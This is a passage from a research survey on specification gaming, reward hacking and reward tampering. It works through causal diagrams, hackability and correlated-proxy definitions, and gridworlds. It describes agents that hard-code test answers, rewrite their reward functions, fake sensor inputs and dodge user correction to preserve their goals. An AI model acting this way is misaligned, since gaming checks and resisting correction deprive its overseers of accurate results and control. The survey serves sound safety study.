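where $C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$. The best response is to change X by $-C_{12}$ and Z by $C_{11}$, so average skill changes by $-C_{12}$. Suppose $C_{11} = 1$ and $C_{22} = 1.25$. If $C_{12} = -0.5$, raising both features together is cheaper than raising them separately, and people who want a higher Z also raise their skill by 0.5. If $C_{12} = 0.5$, they raise Z by the same amount while their skill falls by 0.5. The graph and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, and the costs decide whether people improve.

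The definition used by Miller and colleagues separates the two coding variants. Starting from an unchanged program, the agent's best response leaves W at 0 with weak tests and raises it to 1 with strong tests. But the definition counts every rule that fails to produce improvement as incentivizing gaming, which oddly includes rules that nobody responds to.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, describes models that sort features into causal ones, which can change the true outcome, and proxy ones, which can't. Adding this distinction to the diagram doesn't restore a purely causal test. The program S affects the user's benefit, so it is causal, yet the agent games the tests by changing it.

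But we can split S into F, whether the fault is gone, and H, whether the program contains the tests' answers. W depends only on F, while the reward depends on both. Suppose a program with both features gets the same score as it would with only the higher-scoring one. Then only H has an ICI if the tests are weak, and only F has one if they are strong.

The incentives now differ between the variants, but only because we used our knowledge of W to divide the program. Even with this division, an ICI on something the user doesn't need is not enough to show gaming. If the script rejects any program without a particular header, which the user doesn't need, an honest agent that fixes the fault also has an ICI on the header.

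### Responding to the grader or to the user

A response incentive might reveal more, since it concerns what the decision depends on. An agent that cares only about its score might act differently when it sees a sign that someone is grading it.

Some gaming has this form. In the customer-service setting described earlier, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure gaming by how much more often the tested model omits the rating link for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one, counting any difference in the other direction as zero. This is close to a direct test of whether a policy responds to a variable, because the experimenters set the customer's mood and see whether the decision changes. If friendly customers give good ratings and belligerent ones give bad ratings, an agent that maximizes its average rating has to respond to mood.

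The coding example shows where this fails. Suppose the script tests only half of all jobs, the agent can see which ones, and untested jobs earn nothing. Changing the program takes processor time, which lowers the reward by 0.1. The best policy does nothing on untested jobs. On tested jobs, it hard-codes the answers if the tests are weak, for a reward of 0.8, and fixes the fault if they are strong, for a reward of 0.7. The variable that shows whether a job is tested therefore has a response incentive in both variants, although the agent with strong tests never scores well without doing the work and only neglects the untested jobs. In the original variant with weak tests, the agent observes nothing, so no variable has a response incentive, but the agent still games the tests.

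Evidence from trained models also suggests that sensitivity to grading isn't the main feature of gaming. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured activity along three directions in models' internal activations during reinforcement learning, which it associates with shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. Activity along the shortcut direction closely followed the rate of hacking, while activity along the other two followed it less closely and less consistently. These are correlations, and activity along a direction isn't the same as a causal response to signs of grading. Still, a definition that required the agent to respond to such signs would probably miss many of these hacks.

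The opposite proposal is that an agent games its specification when the user's wishes have no response incentive. Suppose the user requests one of two features and the agent sees the request. If the test results don't depend on the request, an optimal policy can ignore it, and the criterion correctly detects a fault in the reward. But suppose the tests check for the requested feature and hard-coding the right answers earns the most reward. Every optimal policy then has to respond to the request to choose which answers to hard-code, so the criterion misses this case even though the resulting program is worthless.

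Sycophancy is a more familiar case. *MONA* counts a chatbot as reward hacking when it matches a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, which it can do only by responding to those beliefs. The proposal also wrongly includes some honest agents. The agent with strong tests fixes the fault, but the user's wishes have no response incentive because the agent has one fixed task and observes nothing.

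A response incentive is neither good nor bad in itself, so someone has to specify which responses are desirable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that we may want a system to respond to its shutdown button, while a response to an applicant's race may be unfair.

### The same incentives with a different verdict

There is a more general reason why these incentives can't define gaming. Suppose the program's job in the weak-tests variant is to return the number of days in each month of a non-leap year, and all the rewards stay the same. A program that stores the twelve answers is a good solution, so hard-coding now gives the user W = 1.

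No arrow runs from W to the reward or the decision, so the optimal policy and every ICI and response incentive are the same as before. But the agent now gives the user what they wanted. Since the two models have identical incentives and only one involves gaming, a definition of gaming has to refer to the true objective as well as the rewarded one.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an environment in which gaming and honest work earn almost the same reward. A simulated robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. The reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a sensor. Over 20 random layouts with four pieces of dirt each, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt averaged a final reward of 24.0, and one that took it to the bin averaged 23.9. The honest policy disposed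 of 3.6 pieces on average, and the other disposed of none. A neural network trained only on the sensor reward also learned to score well without disposing of anything.

Osei then penalized the robot for covering dirt and for ending the run with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. In this environment, every piece that disappears from the sensor's view either reaches the bin or incurs one of these penalties. The gain in sensor reward minus the number of penalized events therefore equals the number of pieces delivered. The trained robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two pieces, but it also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not fully explain the change. The training reward doesn't explicitly include the true objective, but the designer had to know that objective to choose the penalties.

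### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition with both objectives in it. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy π, and $J_W(\pi)$ for its expected true value. The two objectives are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_W(\pi) > J_W(\pi').$$

The reward and the true objective are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the reward and lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable.

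The definition is rightly relative to an environment and a set of policies. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of cases that hacking arises from the interaction of an objective with the environment, the encoding of the agent's observations, and the agent's available actions. A reward that one agent hacks may be harmless for an agent with fewer available actions.

For example, a cleaning robot's owner might care equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse, so the objectives are hackable. If the robot earns equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom, cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two. The objectives are then unhackable as long as the robot either cleans or skips each room, though it may still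 leave the kitchen dirty. Skalse and colleagues explain that a reward can safely omit details when together they matter less than any single detail it includes.

Small errors in the weights can also matter. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each room it cleans, while the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2. These objectives are unhackable. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 rather than 1), even though it has less true value (2.5 rather than 3).

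In the coding example, the weak-tests variant is hackable because switching from fixing to hard-coding raises the reward and lowers W. With strong tests, no switch between the four options does this, but the agent can also randomize between them. Fixing the fault one time in five and otherwise doing nothing earns an average reward of 0.16 and gives the user 0.2 on average. Switching from that policy to always hard-coding raises the reward to 0.3 and lowers the user's value to 0. The strong-tests variant is therefore hackable as well, even though its optimal policy is honest.

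This is an instance of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two objectives that are unhackable on the larger set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of the objectives is constant. For each policy in an open set, the set also contains every policy that differs from it slightly. The set of all policies contains an open set, so a useful proxy is unhackable there only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true objective does.

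This is because expected reward and expected value are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. For example, with strong tests, if a lottery gives every option a reasonable chance, moving one percentage point from fixing and two from doing nothing to hard-coding raises the expected reward by 0.009 − 0.008 = 0.001 and lowers the user's expected benefit by 0.01.

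It doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that one can generally find an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, one better than the other, any proxy that isn't constant either ranks them correctly and is equivalent to the true objective, or ranks them the wrong way round and is hackable.

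The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment. Such a model can reverse the true ranking of two policies, and on large policy sets this is again essentially unavoidable. This matters here because Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification. Restricting the set to finitely many policies protects less in this case, since the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward don't guarantee a safe model.

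Skalse and colleagues deliberately chose a strict definition because reinforcement learning often fails to find the optimal policy. They call a pair of objectives hackable if any improvement in the proxy could lower the true reward, whichever policies training passes through. They acknowledge that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. Some of the reversals it includes are also harmless. For example, a policy that earns little reward for washing dishes but solves climate change makes the objectives hackable, though no one would expect training to find it. Hackability is a warning about a pair of objectives, and the example of the honest agent with strong tests shows that it can't define what an optimal agent does.

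### Proxies that stop tracking the true objective

Other definitions require that optimization worsen results on the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model towards outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true objective. Applying this definition requires choosing what to compare the result with.

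*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which it calls the base policy. This policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true objective under the reference policy, which excludes a reward that is the negative of what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

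For the coding example, let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_W$ be the standard deviations of R and W under it. The conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{R - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{W - J_W(\pi_0)}{\sigma_W}\right] = r > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J_W(\pi) < J_W(\pi_0),$$

where π is a policy optimized for R. Let the reference policy do nothing half the time and fix the fault half the time. The reward is then 0 when W is 0 and 0.8 when W is 1, so the correlation is r = 1, the highest possible. The user's expected benefit is 0.5. With weak tests, the optimal policy hard-codes the answers and drives this to 0, so the definition classifies it as reward hacking. With strong tests, the correlation is the same and the optimal policy raises the benefit to 1, so there is no hacking.

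The next table applies the main candidates to three models. The last column is the calendar task, where the user needs the answers to be stored.

| Candidate definition | Weak tests (gaming) | Strong tests (honest) | Days in each month (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICI on the reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Path to the reward that avoids W | yes | yes | yes |
| Response incentive on some variable | no | no | no |
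| Hackable objectives, with lotteries | yes | yes | yes |
| No improvement over doing nothing | yes | no | no |
| Correlated proxy, true value below the reference | yes | no | no |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the correlated-proxy definition and calls it less strict than hackability. If a policy earns more reward than the reference policy but has a lower true value, those two policies are enough to make the objectives hackable. The strong-tests variant shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

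Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model trained on human feedback, and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing the proxy made the true reward fall. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left other drivers waiting indefinitely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. For the language model, the true reward was approximated by a larger, more robust reward model, whose score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

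These results show that the definition covers recognized cases of reward hacking. They are weaker evidence that it excludes honest behaviour, because the researchers chose environments where hacking was expected.

Whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference policy. Suppose that, with weak tests, the reference policy fixes the fault half the time and hard-codes the answers half the time. Reward and benefit are then perfectly negatively correlated, so the reward no longer counts as a proxy and the optimal agent no longer counts as reward hacking, even though the agent and its program haven't changed. The classification of the CoastRunners boat also depends on what it is compared with. If the intended outcome is finishing the race, the boat does worse than human players who finish, but no worse than an untrained agent that never does.

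A low threshold can also make the definition miss gaming. Suppose the hard-coded program works on some of the inputs the user cares about and is worth 0.6. That beats the reference policy's 0.5, so the definition doesn't count it as reward hacking, even though the agent passed over a repair worth 1 because faking the repair earned more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this consequence, since they don't think a mediocre result necessarily amounts to hacking. The ordinary notion of specification gaming is broader, because it covers any case where the agent gets a good score without achieving the intended outcome, even if the result is no worse than an earlier policy's.

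Another possible threshold is what would have happened without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this the baseline value and treats anything below it as detrimental. With weak tests, the program would have stayed faulty without the agent, so W would have been 0. The hard-coding agent also produces 0, so by this standard it is useless but not detrimental.

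Marklund and colleagues add a much lower reference point to separate catastrophes from small harms such as a broken vase. It is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer an outcome's value is to this point, the more catastrophic the outcome. This scale measures harm, but an agent can game its specification without causing harm.

The correlation doesn't guarantee anything about actions that the reference policy never takes. In the weak-tests variant, the reference policy never hard-codes, so the correlation can be 1 even though the agent fails completely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true value for policies that stay within the reference policy's range of behaviour. If the agent can only do nothing or fix the fault, raising the reward does raise the user's benefit, but the bound doesn't cover hard-coding.

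In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They note that this worst case can be arbitrarily bad for actions outside the reference policy's range.

### What the diagram still contributes

The causal diagram shows why the correlation breaks down. Reward R and benefit W are correlated under the reference policy because both depend on the program S, and a repair raises both, but neither causes the other. An agent optimizing R looks for any program that raises it, including one with no effect on W. If R instead increased with W and otherwise depended only on independent noise, the agent could earn more reward only by helping the user. A designer can look for paths from S to R that bypass W before training, without knowing the size of each effect.

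The diagram also helps locate the failure. With weak tests, the program has an ICI and the script doesn't, so the remedy is better tests rather than a better-protected script. The correlated-proxy definition doesn't distinguish exploiting weak tests from editing an unprotected script, since W is 0 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires marking some variables as part of the reward process.

This suggests a two-part definition. An agent's objective incentivizes specification gaming if every optimal policy gives a lower expected W than an agreed reference policy. The ICIs then describe how the gaming happens by identifying the variables through which the agent earns its reward. The incentive criterion matched counterfactual fairness more closely because the unfairness consisted of changes in the decision itself, whereas specification gaming is a shortfall in W, which has no effect on the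 optimal policy.

Recent work has put both objectives into one diagram, though without turning it into such a definition. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes reward hacking in language models with the graph

$$D \to X \to \hat{Y} \leftarrow U \to Y.$$

Here D is the model's response, X its surface features, Ŷ the reward model's estimate, Y the true preference and U unobserved aspects of that preference. Maximizing Ŷ leads the model to change features such as length and formatting without affecting Y. But the graph has no directed path from D to Y, so taken literally, no response could satisfy the user better than any other. The graph therefore represents gaming but not the honest alternative. Adding an arrow from D to Y would allow for both, and the functions relating the variables, along with a reference policy, would then have to determine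 which is optimal.

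## How have control incentives been used to describe reward tampering?

A diagram can distinguish an edited scoring script from a set of weak tests only if it marks some variables as part of the reward process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do this in their paper on reward tampering by drawing the reward function as a variable that the agent's actions can change. They then ask which kinds of agent would have a reason to change it.

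### A reward function that actions can change

The analysis begins with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A standard agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards.

Most such models have one fixed reward function. This one has several, which differ in a parameter Θ, and $R(S_t;\Theta)$ is the reward that the function with parameter Θ assigns to the state. The intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, encourages the task the designer has in mind. The implemented reward function, $\Theta_t$, is the program that computes the agent's reward at time t. The same state therefore has two rewards:

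$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)\ \text{(observed)}, \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)\ \text{(intended)}.$$

The implemented function can change between steps, with probabilities

$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid \Theta_t,\,\Theta_*,\,S_t,\,A_t).$$

The dependence on $\Theta_*$ allows the user to correct a faulty function, and the dependence on $A_t$ allows the agent to influence it.

An agent can influence its reward function without tampering with it, for example by asking its user for a correction. To exclude such cases, the paper adds "intended-RF conditions" (RF means reward function), which the user assumes will hold and under which they hope the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually. These conditions typically require the agent not to interfere with the function's source code or training feedback. The model represents them as a set of permitted combinations of state and action.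 An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

The intended conditions in this definition mark which influences are illegitimate, much as the sensitive attribute did for counterfactual fairness. The definition doesn't mention incentives, but it does require someone to supply these conditions. A standard MDP doesn't identify any part of the environment as the reward function, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that one can't determine whether tampering has occurred in it.

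The definition covers both changing the reward function's code and feedback tampering, the paper's term for influencing the people whose feedback trains the function. For example, a robot that receives updates from its manufacturer by radio might forge an update that replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. In a biological parallel from 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

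Incentive criteria address whether an agent would tamper with its reward. In the paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. This is narrower than an instrumental control incentive (ICI), which requires only a change in expected utility. The path criterion can rule out both instrumental goals and ICIs.

If every path in a diagram from a variable to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, better firmware in the fitness tracker discussed earlier was useful only because it improved the recommendation.

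### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a gridworld, a small map of square tiles. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the user wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. The version with a modifiable reward function contains one diamond and two rocks. At each step the agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

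Each parameter has its own tile and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values start reversed, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks. The agent is not supposed to bypass the user's tile or visit the parameter tiles.

An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and brings the diamond and both rocks to the goal area. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

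In the diagram, a path runs from the first action through the next reward function to the reward, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The designer would prefer the agent to earn its reward by changing the state, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The path through $\Theta_2$ shows only that an instrumental goal to tamper is possible. For example, if the implemented reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by changing the function.

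In the gridworld, the reward function has an ICI when the agent's whole policy is treated as a single decision, because the policy can change the reward through the parameters alone. If only the parameters took the values they would have had under a policy of visiting the user and leaving the parameter tiles alone, the same pile of rocks and diamonds would earn −1 per step instead of 3.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose several agents that evaluate future states differently. The table shows the reward each agent counts for a later state $S_t$ when it acts at time k. In the last row, $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that would have been in place if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The last column gives the intended reward once the agent has finished collecting.

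| Agent | Reward counted for $S_t$ | What it collects | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ | diamond and both rocks | −1 |
| Current reward, considering later changes | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | both rocks | −2 |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ | diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$ | diamond | 1 |

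### Judging the future by the current reward function

The idea behind current-reward optimization comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. A current-reward optimizer simulates the future states a plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Changing the later reward function no longer raises the plan's score, which removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent might still gain from a different current function, but it can't influence that function because it was in place before the agent acted.

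This creates a new difficulty because the agent's plans change when its reward function changes. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. What the agent does about its reward function depends on whether it accounts for such reversals when planning.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) express the difference with the do-operator in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that the reward-tampering paper supersedes. An agent can evaluate a policy π under $do(\pi_t = \pi)$, which installs π now and lets later events replace it, or under $do(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)$, which assumes that π stays in force forever. The later paper calls these agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring, respectively, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

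A TI-considering agent predicts that a changed reward function will make its future self act differently. The diagram therefore has a path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1$ is the reward at time 3 as judged by the first reward function. The agent can protect its present aims by making sure that its future self has the same ones. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems would preserve their goals for this reason.

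Preservation is the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for the reward function under three assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows:

- The implemented reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is *uninformative*, in that it gives the agent no information about how states will change.
- Reward functions are *state-based*. They score the state of the world and not the reward function in force at the time.

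In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent gathers rocks, leaves the parameter tiles alone and avoids the user. By walking around the user, it breaks an intended condition and prevents the user from correcting a faulty reward function. Under the paper's definition, this is tampering even though the agent rewrites nothing, and the user ends up worse off than with the standard agent.

A TI-ignoring agent instead chooses each action as if it would control all later actions and keep its current aims. Later actions will in fact follow whatever reward function is then in place, but the agent doesn't plan for this. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that don't resist interruption. The agent's diagram has no path from $\Theta_2$ to any reward it counts, so if reward functions are private and state-based, it has no instrumental goal to influence them. It doesn't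 need the second assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe the later functions.

The user's tile is next to the agent's starting position, on the shortest route to the rocks and diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes this route, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. It also has no reason to seek the correction, so if the user stood away from its route, it would keep collecting rocks.

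Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't recommend either version for every purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function against accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent allows people to change it. The TI-ignoring algorithm is also simpler because it doesn't need to predict future reward functions. The TI-considering algorithm must work backwards from the last decision, because the value of each choice depends on what the agent would later do under each possible reward function.

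These designs can fail when their assumptions don't hold. If other parties can inspect the reward function, it isn't private, and an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a changed function would reveal something useful about the world, a TI-considering agent might change the function just to see the reaction.

### Learning what the user wants

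The other approach lets an agent plan for corrections without influencing them. When a user keeps updating a reward function, that function is the output of a learning process that takes the user's data as input. If the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects on average, it gains nothing by pushing the process towards an easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

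A direct learning agent tries to maximize the intended reward, which depends on $\Theta_*$. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ and can't influence it, but it assigns probabilities to its possible values and updates them using the user's data $D_t$. If the data are private, contain no information about how states will change, and don't enter the reward directly, every path from the data to the rewards runs through the agent's actions. In that case, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

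Suppose the agent in the gridworld initially thinks the user is equally likely to want only rocks or only diamonds. The expected value of delivering either is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. After visiting a trustworthy user, the agent knows that a diamond is worth 1. It therefore goes to the user first, even if this requires a detour. The parameter tiles don't help it, because standing on them neither changes what the user wants nor provides evidence about it.

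The weak point is the rule for interpreting the user's data. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the data relate to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. One proposal assumes that users are approximately rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption may hold for honest data but may fail for data that the agent has corrupted. If the rule is wrong, the agent can also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

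A counterfactual-reward agent removes the need to specify this rule. It estimates what the implemented reward function would have been if it had followed a safe policy designed to have little influence on the user, then uses that function to score the states it actually expects to reach. Its diagram contains two copies of most variables, one for the actual world and one for the world under the safe policy. The counterfactual oracle uses the same method, earning reward only for answers that nobody reads.

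In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the corrected reward function would reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Changing the actual parameters doesn't alter what they would have been under the safe policy. Under the same three assumptions as before, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make it better evidence about the counterfactual one.

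This approach works only if the user's corrections follow stable causal rules that the agent can learn and that hold in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. The agent may also ignore an actual correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

Agents in both learning designs still have an incentive to gather information. This is usually desirable, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. As a compromise, they suggest an agent that learns in one of these ways but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. It can still plan for corrections. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this.

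### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can also leave the reward function intact but give it false inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case, the delusion box, which an agent builds around itself and its reward function to control all the inputs to both.

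An implemented reward function relies on some relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship may vary within limits, for example when the agent turns its head and its camera moves with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it RF-input tampering when the agent changes the relationship beyond the intended range.

The definition refers to task-relevant features because using the relationship to the whole state would be too permissive. If the agent puts a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it, but the relationship between the camera's image and the number of diamonds in the goal area has changed.

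The model is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has full access to the state. They receive an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes the relationship between the task-relevant features and the observation. Input tampering means pushing $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ shows that this may be an instrumental goal for a standard agent.

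In the corresponding gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a sticker on part of the camera lens. A standard agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, although the world contains only one diamond. A fifth sticker would remove all the others.

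The stickers also hide things from the agent, because it receives the same observations as the reward function. This gives the agent some reason to keep those observations accurate. If the two had separate sensors, the agent could falsify the reward function's observations without losing information itself, and its net incentive to tamper would be stronger.

The paper excludes gaming from reward tampering only when it leaves the reward process alone, as in the CoastRunners case. Input tampering, in which the agent fools the reward function with altered input, counts as both gaming and reward tampering.

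*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws the boundary differently. It treats wireheading, or interference with the measurement of reward, as a subset of reward hacking, but still separates it from other reward hacking in practice because the two need different remedies.

How we classify the coding agent's behaviour depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Editing the script is tampering with the reward function if leaving the script alone is one of the intended conditions. Hard-coding the answers looks like ordinary gaming if we treat the script as inspecting the program, but we can also treat the test results as an observation of whether the fault is gone. In a footnote, the paper defines the relationship between a task-relevant feature and the input, "somewhat loosely", by how an earlier intervention on the feature would affect the input. Once the answers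 are hard-coded, fixing or restoring the fault doesn't change the test results, so hard-coding is also input tampering by this definition.

### Rewarding histories and beliefs

One remedy is to let the reward function depend on everything the agent has done and observed. The reward can then depend on whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy, so if some such policy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only for following it. In the gridworld, this function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping, so the agent would gain nothing by visiting the sticker tile.

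This proves that a solution exists, but it is rarely practical, because someone who could write such a reward function could usually program the policy directly. History-based rewards also don't prevent tampering with the reward function itself, because the old function can't penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead. A planning agent forecasts its observations with a predictive model, which summarizes the past in a belief state $B_t$, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of rocks and diamonds. The reward becomes $R(B_t;\Theta)$. An agent that puts a sticker on its own camera can remember that the diamond is fake, so the sticker need not change its belief about the goal area.

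The agent might then tamper with the predictive model. Suppose one model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second, although nothing in the world had changed. This is another case of time-inconsistency, with the same two possible kinds of agent. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, or change its reward function to match a new model. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

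Removing this incentive doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. The reward function must still interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can game it by entering states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. Both conditions can be met in the gridworld. The view is clear at the start, and the agent can restore it later, so training a model to predict future observations encourages it to track where the real diamond is.

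### What the diagrams establish

A diagram can show the absence of instrumental goals but "never their presence", so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to influence its reward function. They make the stronger claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no such goal, given the assumptions.

The designs are meant to remove the agent's reason to tamper, not its opportunity. The authors expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt the reward process, but that an agent with no reason to attack it should remain safe in this respect as it becomes more capable. They do not address harmful side effects or the problem of choosing a good reward function.

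They also limit their concern to "outer alignment", meaning the objective that training sets, not whether the trained system pursues it. In a companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues state the assumption behind the diagrams more openly. After training, a system may receive no reward at all, so its utility is "a kind of fiction". The incentives help predict the system's behavior only if it acts as if it were still maximizing its training reward. They expect this to become a better description as AI systems advance.

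### Later designs and a criticism

Later work has turned current-reward optimization into a practical filter for training data. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe an agent that responds to a surprising reward by training two policies for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. The agent scores both policies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. This largely prevented reward hacking in their experiments, which included a version of rocks and diamonds.

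The method keeps an agent faithful to its current reward function, so it doesn't help when that function is flawed. It needs initial data free of hacking, since an agent that begins with bad preferences may entrench them. Opryshko and colleagues also point out that it wouldn't have stopped the CoastRunners boat if the agent had already learned to value the targets.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, wants an agent that is as willing to accept changes as the TI-ignoring agent, but builds that willingness into the reward. He notes that Orseau and Armstrong's method requires a description of the environment that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. His own method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. It then sets the reward for each action to the value that action would have had if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them.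 The agent considers only the immediate reward, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later.

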